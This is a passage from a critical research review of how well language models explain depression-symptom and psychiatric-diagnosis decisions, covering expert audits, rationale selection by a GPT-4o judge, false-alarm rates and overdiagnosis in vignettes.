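*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) helps interpret the 0.597, because it compares cosines from one Sentence-BERT-type model with human ratings. Pairs with a cosine from 0.5 to 0.6 had a median human rating of 0.42, meaning they shared some details but were not equivalent. From 0.6 to 0.7, the median was 0.60, meaning roughly equivalent with important differences. This is only a rough guide, because Li and colleagues do not name the exact model they used for their comparison. Neither Tacheny nor the simulation study tested nomic-embed-text, so there is no similar guide for Gemma's 0.78.

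The two tests also differ in ways that should have raised one figure or the other. Li and colleagues included only cases in which both the proposed symptom and the final decision were right, while Gemma had examples of the psychologist's reasons in its prompt and could copy their format. A fair comparison would use the same sentences, the same embedding model and a baseline. The baseline matters because the psychologist's reasons repeat phrases about DSM-5 and its criteria, so two reasons for quite different sentences may already have a fairly high cosine. Neither team reports the cosine for such pairs.

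### The psychiatrist's audit

The audit is a more direct test because a consultant psychiatrist graded the explanations themselves. The psychiatrist scored 32 explanations from 1 to 5 for alignment with DSM-5 and for clinical usefulness, without knowing the dataset's label or whether the decision was right. Li and colleagues had included only correct decisions in an earlier pilot, but for the audit they took eight explanations each from true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

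| Decision | Correct? | Share of test set | DSM-5 alignment | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 64.8% | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Present | No | 20.4% | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Absent | Yes | 9.6% | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| Absent | No | 5.2% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Equal groups make it possible to study rare outcomes, but a plain average would give them too much influence. A wrong "absent" makes up a quarter of the audit and only a twentieth of the system's output. Li and colleagues therefore weighted each group by its share of the test set. With eight whole-number grades per group, 1.88 is 1.875 before rounding and 3.62 is 3.625, so the sums are:

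- Alignment: 0.648 × 3.50 + 0.204 × 1.875 + 0.096 × 3.625 + 0.052 × 3.00 = 3.15
- Usefulness: 0.648 × 2.75 + 0.204 × 1.875 + 0.096 × 2.625 + 0.052 × 2.00 = 2.52

Without the weights, the averages would have been 3.00 for alignment and 2.31 for usefulness. The middle of the scale is 3, so the weighted average was slightly above the middle for alignment and clearly below it for usefulness. No group of explanations averaged as high as 3 for usefulness, not even the explanations of correct decisions.

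Alignment was 3.50 when the system correctly called a symptom present and 1.88 when it wrongly did so. With eight explanations in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.55, so the gap of 1.62 is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gap is almost inevitable, because an explanation of why a sentence shows a symptom that isn't there has to misread either the sentence or the criterion, and a psychiatrist will usually notice. Yang and colleagues found much the same in 2023 when they graded ChatGPT's explanations of wrong labels.

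The choice of which explanations to grade therefore affects the results. If Li and colleagues had graded only correct decisions, as in the pilot, the weighted alignment score would have been 3.52 instead of 3.15. Chen and Lin's 100 explanations were all for correct labels, and the 209 that Bao and colleagues' three graders judged in the earlier study of quoted evidence apparently were too. So both studies probably overestimate the quality of the explanations a user would get.

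A user who looks only at flagged symptoms would see many of the bad explanations. The shares in the table correspond to 210 correct and 66 wrong "present" decisions among the 324 test sentences, so by the dataset's labels, 24% of the explanations that affirmed a symptom were unsupported rationales. The results for individual symptoms imply that 51 of the 66 wrong decisions were for sentences whose annotated symptom was absent. In the other 15, the sentence showed a symptom, but not the one the encoder had proposed. The psychiatrist commented on one such case, in which the encoder had matched a sentence about a suicide attempt with an unrelated symptom.

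The weighted score also depends on the mix of sentences. If half of the annotated symptoms were absent, instead of a quarter, the checker's error rates would lower the alignment score to about 3.0, even if the explanations were just as good. Absent symptoms would be far more common still in ordinary posts, but most sentences without a symptom would be easier to reject there than in ReDSM5, because search systems picked the ReDSM5 sentences for their resemblance to symptoms.

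All of these scores need some caution because the only grader was a psychiatrist who co-authored the paper and had reviewed the clinical side of the system. Blinding prevents a bias towards correct decisions, but not general leniency or severity towards the system. The audit did not include the psychologist's own reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether 3.50 is mediocre or close to what a human expert's one-sentence reason would get. With so few explanations, the overall alignment score has a margin of error of at least ±0.6.

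### A disagreement over the label

In at least one case, the psychiatrist's clinical judgement differed from the dataset's label. The psychiatrist graded without the label, so the disagreement cannot have been a reaction to it. Li and colleagues do not describe the sentence or name the symptom.

Li and colleagues treat the case as a limitation of the source annotations, not of the model. They may be right, but the evidence is a disagreement between two clinicians, and no third clinician reviewed it. In the audit, "correct" means only that the system agreed with the ReDSM5 label, so if the psychiatrist was right about this sentence, the explanation is in the wrong group.

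Each group has only eight explanations, so one such case can shift the result. The grades for wrong "absent" decisions averaged 3.00, with the largest standard deviation of any group (1.69). If one of the eight got a 5 because the psychiatrist agreed with the system, removing it would lower the group's average to 2.71. Some explanations counted as errors in this group may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

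## Scoring rationales against DSM-5 with another model

The psychiatrist who audited explanations on ReDSM5 graded only 32 of them. A language model can grade many thousands. In *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a large "teacher" model write ten rationales for each depression post, used GPT-4o to score each rationale against DSM-5, and trained a smaller "student" model on the highest-scoring one for each post.

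Researchers call this kind of training distillation. MentaLLaMA was trained on ChatGPT's explanations in a similar way. The small model is cheaper to run but also picks up the teacher model's weaknesses. Song and colleagues had noticed that a teacher's rationales for the same post can differ greatly in quality.

### From ten rationales to one

The procedure has four steps.

1. The teacher (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B) receives a post and the question of whether the poster is likely to suffer from "very severe Major Depressive Disorder". It answers yes or no and then explains why. The researchers use a temperature of 1.0, so that the ten attempts differ.
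2. GPT-4o receives the post, one of the rationales and a checklist of the nine DSM-5 symptoms. It returns a score from 1 to 10, without reasons.
3. The researchers keep the rationale with the highest score, together with its yes or no.
4. They join the post, the answer and the rationale into one text and train the student on it. The students were Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, in versions with seven or eight billion parameters.

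For comparison, they trained students in the ordinary way, on the teacher's rationales without selection. In both cases the student learns to write its answer before its reasons, so, as in Bao and colleagues' joint systems, the written rationale cannot have led to the answer.

Song and colleagues give an example of a good rationale and a bad one, both written by GPT-3.5 for the same post. The post's writer is 28, has been depressed since fifth grade, and has tried counseling, medication and therapy. They are coming off Effexor, an antidepressant, because they are tired of the side effects, and they say they are going through hell and are "just tired".

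In one rationale, the tiredness and "going through hell" are signs of serious distress. The researchers call it highly relevant because it can be connected to DSM-5 symptoms such as fatigue. The other rationale is based on the writer's age and the claim that someone depressed since fifth grade is more likely to have the disorder. The researchers call it superficial because it refers to no symptom criteria.

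The contrast is less clear than they suggest. The rationale about tiredness doesn't name fatigue as a symptom, and the writer could be tired from the drug or from stopping it, or could mean "fed up". The rationale about age is crude and aligns poorly with the criteria, but it is grounded in the post, which does mention the long history it cites, and that history would interest a clinician.

### The experts' grades

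Two experts with psychology degrees, who knew the DSM-5 criteria and worked in related research, graded 270 explanations, 30 chosen at random from each of nine models. The nine were three student models, each before training, after ordinary training and after selective training, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher. Both experts scored every explanation from 0 to 3 for consistency, reliability and professionality, the criteria from the MentaLLaMA project.

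Each cell below gives the average before training, after ordinary training and after selective training.

| Student | Consistency | Reliability | Professionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1.88 → 2.41 → 2.81 | 1.62 → 2.25 → 2.69 | 1.56 → 1.96 → 2.44 |
| Llama-3.1 | 2.15 → 2.32 → 2.54 | 1.93 → 2.22 → 2.62 | 1.70 → 1.85 → 2.55 |
| Mistral | 1.97 → 2.33 → 2.79 | 1.84 → 2.27 → 2.66 | 1.77 → 1.97 → 2.73 |

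Every score rose at both stages. Compared with ordinary training, selection raised professionality by an average of 0.65 points, reliability by 0.41 and consistency by 0.36. Professionality is the criterion closest to what GPT-4o was scoring, so its larger gain is not surprising.

The experts' agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.69, which Song and colleagues call acceptable, though many researchers look for at least 0.7. For two graders, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.53 between them. Song and colleagues calculated alpha from ranks, so it also doesn't measure whether one expert was consistently stricter than the other.

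The paper does not report separate grades for correct and incorrect answers, or for "yes" and "no" answers. Unlike Chen and Lin's 100 explanations, the random samples presumably included some false alarms, but the grades for these are averaged with the rest. It also does not report whether the experts knew which model had written each explanation.

### More accurate, or readier to answer yes?

Song and colleagues tested detection with every combination of three teachers, three students and three prompts. Selection raised accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations, and the average gain across all 27 was 3.3 percentage points. Mistral's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.9% when it learned from GPT-3.5's step-by-step rationales, although the paper describes the improvement as universal.

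The best student was Mistral with GPT-4o as its teacher. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% after ordinary training to 91.0% after selective training, while GPT-4o reached 86.9%.

The accuracy gains were much smaller for the students whose explanations the experts graded. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, selection raised Mistral's accuracy from 83.0% to 83.6%, a difference of about 15 posts in a test set of 2,696. It also raised the professionality of Mistral's rationales from 1.97 to 2.73, a considerable improvement with almost no change in accuracy, so better rationales are not good evidence of better decisions.

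The researchers also trained student models on the lowest-scoring of the ten rationales. The highest-scoring rationales gave the best accuracy for all nine pairs of teacher and student, and the lowest-scoring ones often gave the worst. This is a fairer test than the comparison with ordinary training, because both kinds of rationale came from the same ten attempts at the same temperature.

It still doesn't isolate the quality of the reasoning, because the ten attempts may include both "yes" and "no" answers. GPT-4o is instructed to give higher scores to rationales that connect symptoms to the checklist, so for a post from a depression forum, a "yes" with four symptoms would probably outscore a "no". Selection could then change the answers the student learns as well as the reasons.

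The published results fit this explanation. The accuracy and F1 scores are consistent only if about 42% of the test posts were labeled "depressed". On that basis, Mistral found roughly 71% of those posts after ordinary training with GPT-4o as the teacher, and 83% after selective training. Precision stayed at about 95%, so almost all of the improvement came from answering "yes" to more of the depression posts. Choosing the best and worst rationales only from attempts with the same answer would separate the two effects, but Song and colleagues do not report such a test.

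### A label from the forum

This study labels a post "depressed" if it appeared in r/depression, a Reddit forum, whether or not the writer had a diagnosis. Even a post asking how to help a depressed partner counts. The posts come from a dataset that four of the same researchers introduced in *A Simple and Flexible Modeling for Mental Disorder Detection* (2023). They collected 11,416 posts from r/depression and 40,570 from random forums as controls.

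The question to the teacher was also much narrower than the label. Someone could post in r/depression about a bad week, and a careful model might answer that there is no sign of "very severe" major depressive disorder, which would count as a mistake. A student that learns to answer "yes" more readily will score higher on these posts without being any better at detecting depression.

The 2023 paper has some evidence of how well forum labels carry over to other data. Its researchers trained six classifiers on the r/depression data and tested them on RSDD, where the depressed users had reported a diagnosis. The classifiers' AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random depressed user above a random control, was between 50.5% and 52.0%, where 50% is chance. RSDD is an unusually hard test, since its makers removed the diagnosed users' most obvious posts. On eRisk2018, another dataset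 based on users' self-reports, AUC was between 78.1% and 79.5%. The forum labels capture something that applies beyond the forum, but how much depends heavily on the data.

### What GPT-4o's scores measure

Song and colleagues checked scores from GPT-4o and four simpler measures against the experts' grades. The simpler measures were BLEU, cosine similarity, BERTScore and pattern matching, which looks for set phrases that express symptoms. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores rank the rationales identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

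| Automatic measure | Professionality | Reliability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.431 |
| BLEU | 0.257 | 0.286 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore | 0.248 | 0.328 | 0.374 |
| Pattern matching | 0.223 | −0.001 | 0.075 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.180 | 0.232 | 0.255 |

GPT-4o was clearly the best measure of professionality. Its correlation of 0.565 is about as high as that between the two experts, so it is unreasonable to expect much more.

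GPT-4o's correlation with reliability, the criterion for grounding in the post, was only 0.327. The paper describes GPT-4o's correlations as consistently higher than those of the other measures, but BERTScore reached 0.328 here. The difference is meaningless, since correlations from a few hundred explanations have a margin of error of around ±0.1. But even a tie is a poor result for GPT-4o, because it had the post in its prompt, whereas BERTScore apparently just compared each rationale with the DSM-5 symptom descriptions. Access to the post seems to have given GPT-4o no advantage in judging whether a rationale was true to it.

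Even the 0.565 may overstate how well GPT-4o did in the selection step, where it had to rank ten rationales by the same teacher for the same post. The experts graded rationales from nine models of very different quality, and ranking an untrained model's poor rationale below a trained model's good one is fairly easy. The ten rationales for a post differ less from one another, and Song and colleagues did not have the experts grade any of those sets.

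### How selection could reward clinical language

GPT-4o's instructions help explain the weak link with reliability. A rationale scores 1–2 if it makes no reference to the checklist, 5–6 if it makes basic references to it, and 9–10 if it is "highly relevant and comprehensive" and covers both key and minor symptoms "with clear evidence". The upper levels require accuracy and evidence, but no level describes a rationale that names a symptom the post doesn't support, so there is no set penalty for that error.

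Of the two rationales about the band player at the start of this report, one is sound and the other is fluent but lists four unsupported symptoms. If GPT-4o checked every claim against the post, it would score the fluent one far below the sound one. But if it mostly compared the rationales with the checklist, it would score the fluent one higher, and the student would learn to write like that.

Picking the best of ten rationales makes such errors more likely. If each rationale had a 10% chance of including an unsupported symptom that GPT-4o scores as real, the chance that at least one of ten independent rationales included one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the extra symptom raised the score enough for its rationale to be picked, an error in 10% of the teacher's rationales would end up in about 65% of the training data. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to any judge that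 rewards coverage more reliably than it detects mistakes.

Research on LLM judges in medicine suggests that an answer's length and style may bias their scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists a preference for longer answers and an overvaluation of "fluent but weak reasoning" among the possible biases. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which clinical LLM judges appeared to favour AI-written answers over human ones, partly because of their length and style.

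A judge may also miss errors that it would make itself. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that models from the same family share gaps in their knowledge, so one may approve the other's mistakes. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 36 reported no test for bias. In a third of the detection experiments, GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge. In the experiment that the experts graded, the teacher was GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model.

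### Evidence that grounding improved

The experts' grades are the best evidence against the worry that selection mainly taught the students to invent symptoms in clinical language. Inventing symptoms should have lowered reliability, but reliability rose for all three students, by 0.39 to 0.44 points more than with ordinary training.

There is reason for caution about these scores, because a polished clinical explanation may have seemed more trustworthy to the experts in general, which would raise its reliability score along with the others. Some rationales may also be unsupported. Mistral averaged 2.66 after selective training, so between 11% and 34% of its grades fell short of "completely trustworthy", depending on how low those grades were.

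An example in the paper's appendix also suggests better grounding. The poster has no energy, was "the dumbest kid in the class", expects nothing good to happen and hopes the world ends soon. After ordinary training, Llama-2 wrote about the poster's difficulty talking, reasoning and empathizing with others, and quoted a "sinking feeling" of awfulness. None of this is in the printed post. Song and colleagues paraphrased the post for privacy, but that should not have removed whole topics, so either the model invented the evidence or the explanation belongs to another post.

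After selective training, Llama-2 cited the writer's lack of energy, low self-opinion and hopelessness, all of which the post supports. It also listed suicidal ideation, explaining that the writer wants the world to end sooner so as to be "put down". In the printed post, the writer only hopes that the world ends. A clinician would want to ask about that, but it isn't clearly a suicidal thought.

The researchers rated each point in these explanations for clinical relevance. They gave full credit to the ordinary student's point about confusion over emotions, although nothing in the printed post corresponds to it. They also gave hopelessness full credit in this example but only partial credit in a second. People who focus on whether a rationale sounds clinically relevant can evidently overlook missing evidence too.

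### Vocal nodules and other checklists

Song and colleagues tested whether the DSM-5 checklist affected the scores by replacing it with other texts and having GPT-4o score the rationales again. The text least related to depression was a Wikipedia list of signs of vocal nodules (growths on the vocal cords), including hoarseness, throat clearing and a history of yelling.

| Checklist given to GPT-4o | Correlation with experts' professionality grades | Correlation with scores under the DSM-5 depression checklist |
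|---|---|---|
| Vocal nodules | 0.172 | 0.307 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.383 | 0.513 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| PHQ-9 | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| DSM-5 depression | 0.565 | 1.000 |

The correlation with the experts rises steadily as the checklist gets closer to depression, so GPT-4o did use the checklist text. But even with the vocal nodules checklist, which has almost nothing to do with depression, the correlation was a small but statistically significant 0.172, nearly the same as the 0.180 for cosine similarity. GPT-4o's scores must therefore depend partly on something other than the checklist. This could be the rationale's fluency, its length or the number of symptoms it mentions. It could also be what GPT-4o learned about depression in training, because the prompt still described it as an expert in diagnosing the disorder.

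The schizophrenia result is stranger. The printed checklist is recognizably the definition of delusional disorder, a different condition, and includes the statement that Criterion A for schizophrenia has *never* been met. It lists no symptoms of depression, and its only mention of depressive episodes is that any have been brief. Even with this checklist, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.383 with the experts' grades for professionality, well above the best of the simpler measures (0.257). The anxiety result is less surprising, because the criteria for anxiety share fatigue, poor sleep and trouble concentrating with those for depression.

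The depression checklist used for scoring also covers only part of DSM-5. It includes the nine symptoms, most of them with "nearly every day", but omits the five-symptom minimum, the requirements for a core symptom and for impairment, and the exclusions. For psychomotor change, it lists slowed thought and reduced movement but omits agitation and the condition that other people can observe the change. A rationale could therefore score 10 even if it bases a diagnosis on only a few symptoms, which the question about "very severe" depression encourages.

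### Training without a judge

A more recent paper, *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use a judge. It trains a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The model has to reason in five stages taken from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate events. The stages cover what happened, how the writer sees it, whether they feel able to cope, how they react, and what mental state results. The model gives its answer last, so here the reasoning could influence it.

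During training, the model receives one reward for the right label and another for completing all five stages in order. This training improved detection across eight mental health datasets by an average of 10.4 points in weighted F1 over the best competing reinforcement learning method. However, the reward for the stages requires only that each one contain some text, so a rationale with an invented symptom receives as much reward as a well-supported one if the label is right.

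## How often models report symptoms or disorders that are not there

When a model reports a symptom that isn't there, any rationale it gives is unsupported. The number of unsupported rationales therefore depends partly on how often models make this mistake. Two studies have counted false positives, one for symptoms in single sentences and the other for disorders in case histories.

Neither study grades free-text rationales. The models could only answer yes or no in the first study, and they listed diagnoses or answered yes-or-no questions in the second. The counts measure how many false claims a model would have to justify, but not how convincing its justifications would be.

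### 1,708 false alarms in 624 sentences

In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting language models to recognise the 21 BDI-II symptoms. They used a version of BDI-Sen made up of 1,516 single sentences from Reddit's mental health communities. A sentence counts as evidence of a symptom only if the writer is describing their own current state.

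The dataset separates hard negatives from soft ones. These invented sentences would all be hard negatives for loss of interest:

- "I slept two hours last night" is evidence of a different symptom.
- "In my first year of college I didn't care about anything" is about the past.
- "If they close the climbing gym, I'll have nothing to look forward to" is hypothetical.

A soft negative, such as a question about which laptop to buy, is unrelated to any symptom and is much easier to reject.

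The models judged each of the 624 sentences in the test set for all 21 symptoms, which makes 13,104 pairs of a sentence and a symptom. Only 122 of these pairs are positive, meaning the sentence is real evidence of the symptom, and the other 12,982 are negative. The table shows how the small model Gemma 3 4B did with four methods. The false alarm rate is the share of negative pairs that the model called positive.

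| Method | False positives | False alarm rate | Missed (of 122) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the symptom in the prompt | 421 | 3.2% | Unclear | At most 22% |
| Definition and labeled examples in the prompt | 1,708 | 13.2% | 21 | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning on labeled sentences | 533 | 4.1% | 51 | 11.8% |
| Definition and written guideline in the prompt | Fewer than 421 | Below 3.2% | 38 | Above 16% |

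With labeled examples in the prompt, Gemma found 101 of the 122 true pairs but also reported 1,708 false ones, an average of 2.7 false symptoms per sentence. Its precision was 5.6%. If Gemma had written a rationale for each symptom it reported, nearly all the rationales would have been unsupported.

The paper gives the number of misses with the definition alone as 5, which contradicts its description of the definition alone as missing more than the examples (21) or the guideline (38). The printed number has probably lost a digit. Even if 5 were right, precision would be only 117 / (117 + 421) = 22%.

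Precision is so low partly because less than 1% of the pairs contain real evidence. The 13% rate also understates the problem. Most of the negative pairs are easy, since 520 of the 624 sentences contain no symptom. The checker that accepted most of the absent symptoms in ReDSM5 had a harder task, because a psychologist had linked each sentence to the symptom in question.

Some of these false alarms are errors only under the BDI-II, which has separate items for loss of energy and tiredness or fatigue, and for loss of interest and loss of pleasure. DSM-5 treats each pair as one symptom. A model that reports loss of energy for a sentence about being tired all the time is wrong on this test, but a rationale citing that sentence would be correct under DSM-5. Bao and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,708 are of this kind.

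Adding examples to the prompt made the results worse for all eight models in the study. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models picked up superficial cues from the few positive examples, and that the hard negatives confused them because they differ so subtly from real evidence. The balance of the examples may also have contributed, since the prompt had up to 15 positive and 15 negative examples per symptom, which could suggest that "yes" is right about half the time.

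### Turning examples into a written guideline

The fourth method, Symptom Induction, also starts from labeled examples, but the model that does the classifying never receives them.

1. For each symptom, the researchers pick up to 15 sentences that are evidence of it and an equal number that are not, including hard negatives.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, reads these examples and writes a short guideline. It contains a core question to ask of each sentence, patterns that count as evidence, patterns that don't, typical vocabulary and some borderline cases.
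3. The smaller model receives the definition, the guideline and a new sentence, and answers yes or no.

The larger model writes each guideline only once, and any other model can then use it. A clinician can also read and correct the guideline, which is impossible with the weights of a fine-tuned model. The guideline states the rule the model was given, but it doesn't prove that the model applied it.

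Symptom Induction had the best overall score for six of the eight models, measured by weighted F1, which counts each symptom in proportion to its number of true sentences. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 0.267 with the definition alone to 0.389 with the guideline, which was the highest in the study but still low.

| Symptom | Definition | Examples | Fine-tuning | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crying | 0.556 | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.714 |
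| Loss of pleasure | 0.154 | 0.224 | 0.120 | 0.508 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.318 | 0.238 | 0.341 | 0.500 |
| Sadness | 0.455 | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| Tiredness or fatigue | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| Loss of interest | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.095 | 0.286 |
| Worthlessness | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| Loss of energy | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Loss of interest in sex | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

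These are Gemma 3 4B's F1 scores for nine of the 21 symptoms. Crying has a distinctive vocabulary, so writing a rule for it is fairly easy. The guideline for loss of energy relies on words such as "tired" and "drained", which describe tiredness just as well.

The averages for Gemma 3 4B don't support Bao and colleagues' claim that the gains were especially large for infrequent symptoms. Compared with the definition alone, the guideline raised weighted F1 by 0.122, but it raised the plain average, which counts every symptom equally, by only 0.088. If rare symptoms had gained most, the plain average should have risen more. No method worked for the rarest symptoms. Loss of interest in sex has only one true sentence in the test set, and one or two examples provide little basis for a general guideline. Symptoms average about six true sentences each, so one more hit or miss can also change a symptom's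 score considerably.

The guideline's advantage over the definition almost disappeared on PsySym, which has different symptom categories. On its depression sentences, Gemma 3 4B had an average F1 of 0.594 with the definition and 0.598 with the guideline. For crying, the guideline's F1 fell from 0.714 on BDI-Sen to 0.083, probably because the researchers had to match 14 PsySym categories to 21 BDI-II symptoms. Sentences about low mood without any tears may have been labelled as crying, which the guideline defines more strictly.

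Some of the improvement on BDI-Sen may also come from the size of the model that wrote the guidelines, Gemma 3 27B. It is larger than any of the models that used them, and Bao and colleagues did not test guidelines written by a smaller model.

### Do larger models raise fewer false alarms?

The eight models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. The models' false alarm rates are therefore a poor guide to how a leading commercial model would perform on the same sentences.

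The nearest evidence on larger models comes from interviews instead of posts. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) had a trained actor play three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. Ten models read the transcripts and rated 100 symptoms in each interview as present, absent or not assessable. For comparison, 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, watched one or more of the interviews on video. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

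The researchers examined the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in detail. Across the 300 ratings, it marked 9 absent symptoms as present, compared with 14 for the clinicians' most common answer. It also marked 10 symptoms as present when the experts considered the interview insufficient to judge, compared with 16 for the clinicians. In total, the model reported 19 unsupported symptoms and the clinicians reported 30. In the depression interview alone, the totals were 2 for the model and 4 for the clinicians.

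GPT-5.1 did far better than Gemma 3 4B, but its task was easier because it worked from interviews rather than posts. An interviewer asks about symptoms and follows up on vague answers for half an hour, whereas a post contains only what the writer chose to mention. The researchers also selected GPT-5.1 because it did best on these same three interviews, so the results probably overstate how well it would do on others.

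GPT-5.1 could also decline to judge, unlike the models that Bao and colleagues tested. It often did, and its most common mistake was rating an absent symptom as "not assessable" (28 cases). That error is fairly harmless in a rationale, because it leads to a statement that evidence is missing rather than a claim that the symptom is present. Lenz and colleagues had the models write a brief justification for each rating but scored only the ratings.

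Including the official definition of each symptom in the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy in this study. Average accuracy across the ten models fell from 0.63 to 0.61. GPT-5.1's overall accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.72, but in the depression interview its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.81, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

### Disorders that the patient does not have

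A model can also recognise every symptom correctly and still name too many disorders. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Francisco tested for this with vignettes (short written case histories) from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book that gives the right diagnoses for each case. According to *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026), they used 93 vignettes, some to refine the prompts and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

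In the direct approach, the model read a vignette and named the diagnoses. In the other approach, the researchers adapted decision trees from a DSM-5-TR handbook that clinicians use to tell similar disorders apart. They turned each tree into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. The model answered one question at a time, and its answers determined the next question and the final diagnosis, if any.

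GPT-4o did best. The counts in the last two rows are calculated per 100 diagnoses in the book, assuming the percentages pool all the cases.

| GPT-4o | Direct | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.4% | 65.3% |
| Recall | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| Wrong diagnoses | 113 | 38 |
| Missed diagnoses | 23 | 29 |

Without the trees, GPT-4o made about three wrong diagnoses for every two correct ones. The trees removed two-thirds of the wrong ones. Across the study's six comparisons, the rise in precision was statistically significant in all six, but recall also fell significantly in four. GPT-4o's loss of recall was not significant.

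The trees needed some work before the models could use them. Dolan reports that the models at first confused substance use with medication side effects and misread clinical terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that a person experiences as alien. Giving a model an expert's rule is therefore not enough if the model interprets the rule's terms differently from the expert.

The vignettes cover all kinds of mental disorder, so these figures are not a false alarm rate for depression. The figures also come almost entirely from patients who had some disorder. Sarma told Dolan that vignettes are much easier to diagnose than real patients, and expected models to perform much worse in practice.

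*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, used 106 vignettes with 163 correct diagnoses. It tested a self-check instead of decision trees. The model compared its own diagnoses in pairs and decided whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. Two of the models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer.

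| Model | Wrong diagnoses, direct → self-check | Missed diagnoses, direct → self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 → 79 | 39 → 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 → 72 | 38 → 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 → 67 | 36 → 42 |
| o3-pro | 48 → 40 | 28 → 37 |

The reasoning models made fewer wrong diagnoses even without the self-check. When asked directly, o3-pro had a precision of 76%, higher than GPT-4o's with the decision trees, although the two studies didn't use exactly the same cases.

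One vignette describes a person with no disorder, but every model gave that person at least one diagnosis. The prompt probably contributed, because it introduced each case as a patient with "one or more" disorders. When a model gave only one diagnosis, the self-check could not have corrected it, because the check works by comparing at least two. Someone flagging social media posts would constantly encounter people like the one in this vignette, because most people who post have no disorder.

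### What the rules cost in missed cases

On BDI-Sen, replacing the examples with a guideline removed at least 1,287 false alarms but raised the number of missed symptoms from 21 to 38, lowering recall from 83% to 69%. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes. The guideline also produced fewer errors of both kinds than fine-tuning did. The decision trees removed about 13 wrong diagnoses for each additional correct diagnosis that GPT-4o missed.

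The self-check removes fewer wrong diagnoses for each correct one lost when a model makes fewer false alarms to begin with. GPT-4.1's self-check removed 36 wrong diagnoses and 5 correct ones, while o3-pro's removed 8 wrong and 9 correct. Sarma and colleagues name o3-pro with the self-check as the best performer because of its precision, but o3-pro's F1 over all the diagnoses was slightly higher without the self-check, at 0.78 against 0.77.

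Human therapists face the same trade-off. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* found that checklists helped therapists avoid diagnosing disorders that weren't there, but therapists who used them were more likely to make no diagnosis when a disorder was evident. The checklists also made therapists more confident in their decisions.

The guidelines list patterns that don't count as evidence, and the decision trees have branches that rule a disorder out. A bare definition mostly describes what the symptom is, which may be why definitions helped the ReDSM5 checker and the models that read the interviews so little. This is a guess, because Bao and colleagues did not test their guidelines without the exclusions.

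## Clinical interviews: checking a rationale against the whole diagnostic rule

A rationale about a single post can usually name only a symptom or two. Li and colleagues accept this limit in ReDSM5, where a label means only that a sentence corresponds to a symptom, regardless of how long the symptom lasts, how severe it is or whether it impairs the writer's life. In an interview, a clinician can ask when each symptom began, how often it occurs and what else might explain it.

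Suppose a clinician interviews the band player from the invented post. Nearly every day for the past two weeks, they have slept badly, eaten little, felt exhausted and worthless, and struggled to concentrate. Their mood is otherwise fine, and they still love band practice. A rationale could list these five symptoms, quote the patient correctly for each, and conclude that the patient meets Criterion A. That conclusion would be wrong because neither core symptom is present.

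### EGDR and its two scores

*Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompting method called evidence-guided diagnostic reasoning (EGDR) and a way to score the result. The model reads a conversation between a patient and a clinician, then works through the diagnostic rule in five steps.

1. It lists the patient's symptoms.
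2. It finds the three disorders that fit them best in a knowledge graph, which stores DSM-5 as short links such as "major depressive disorder → has symptom → depressed mood".
3. It checks whether the symptoms meet the criteria.
4. It checks the exclusions.
5. It gives a diagnosis and its reasoning.

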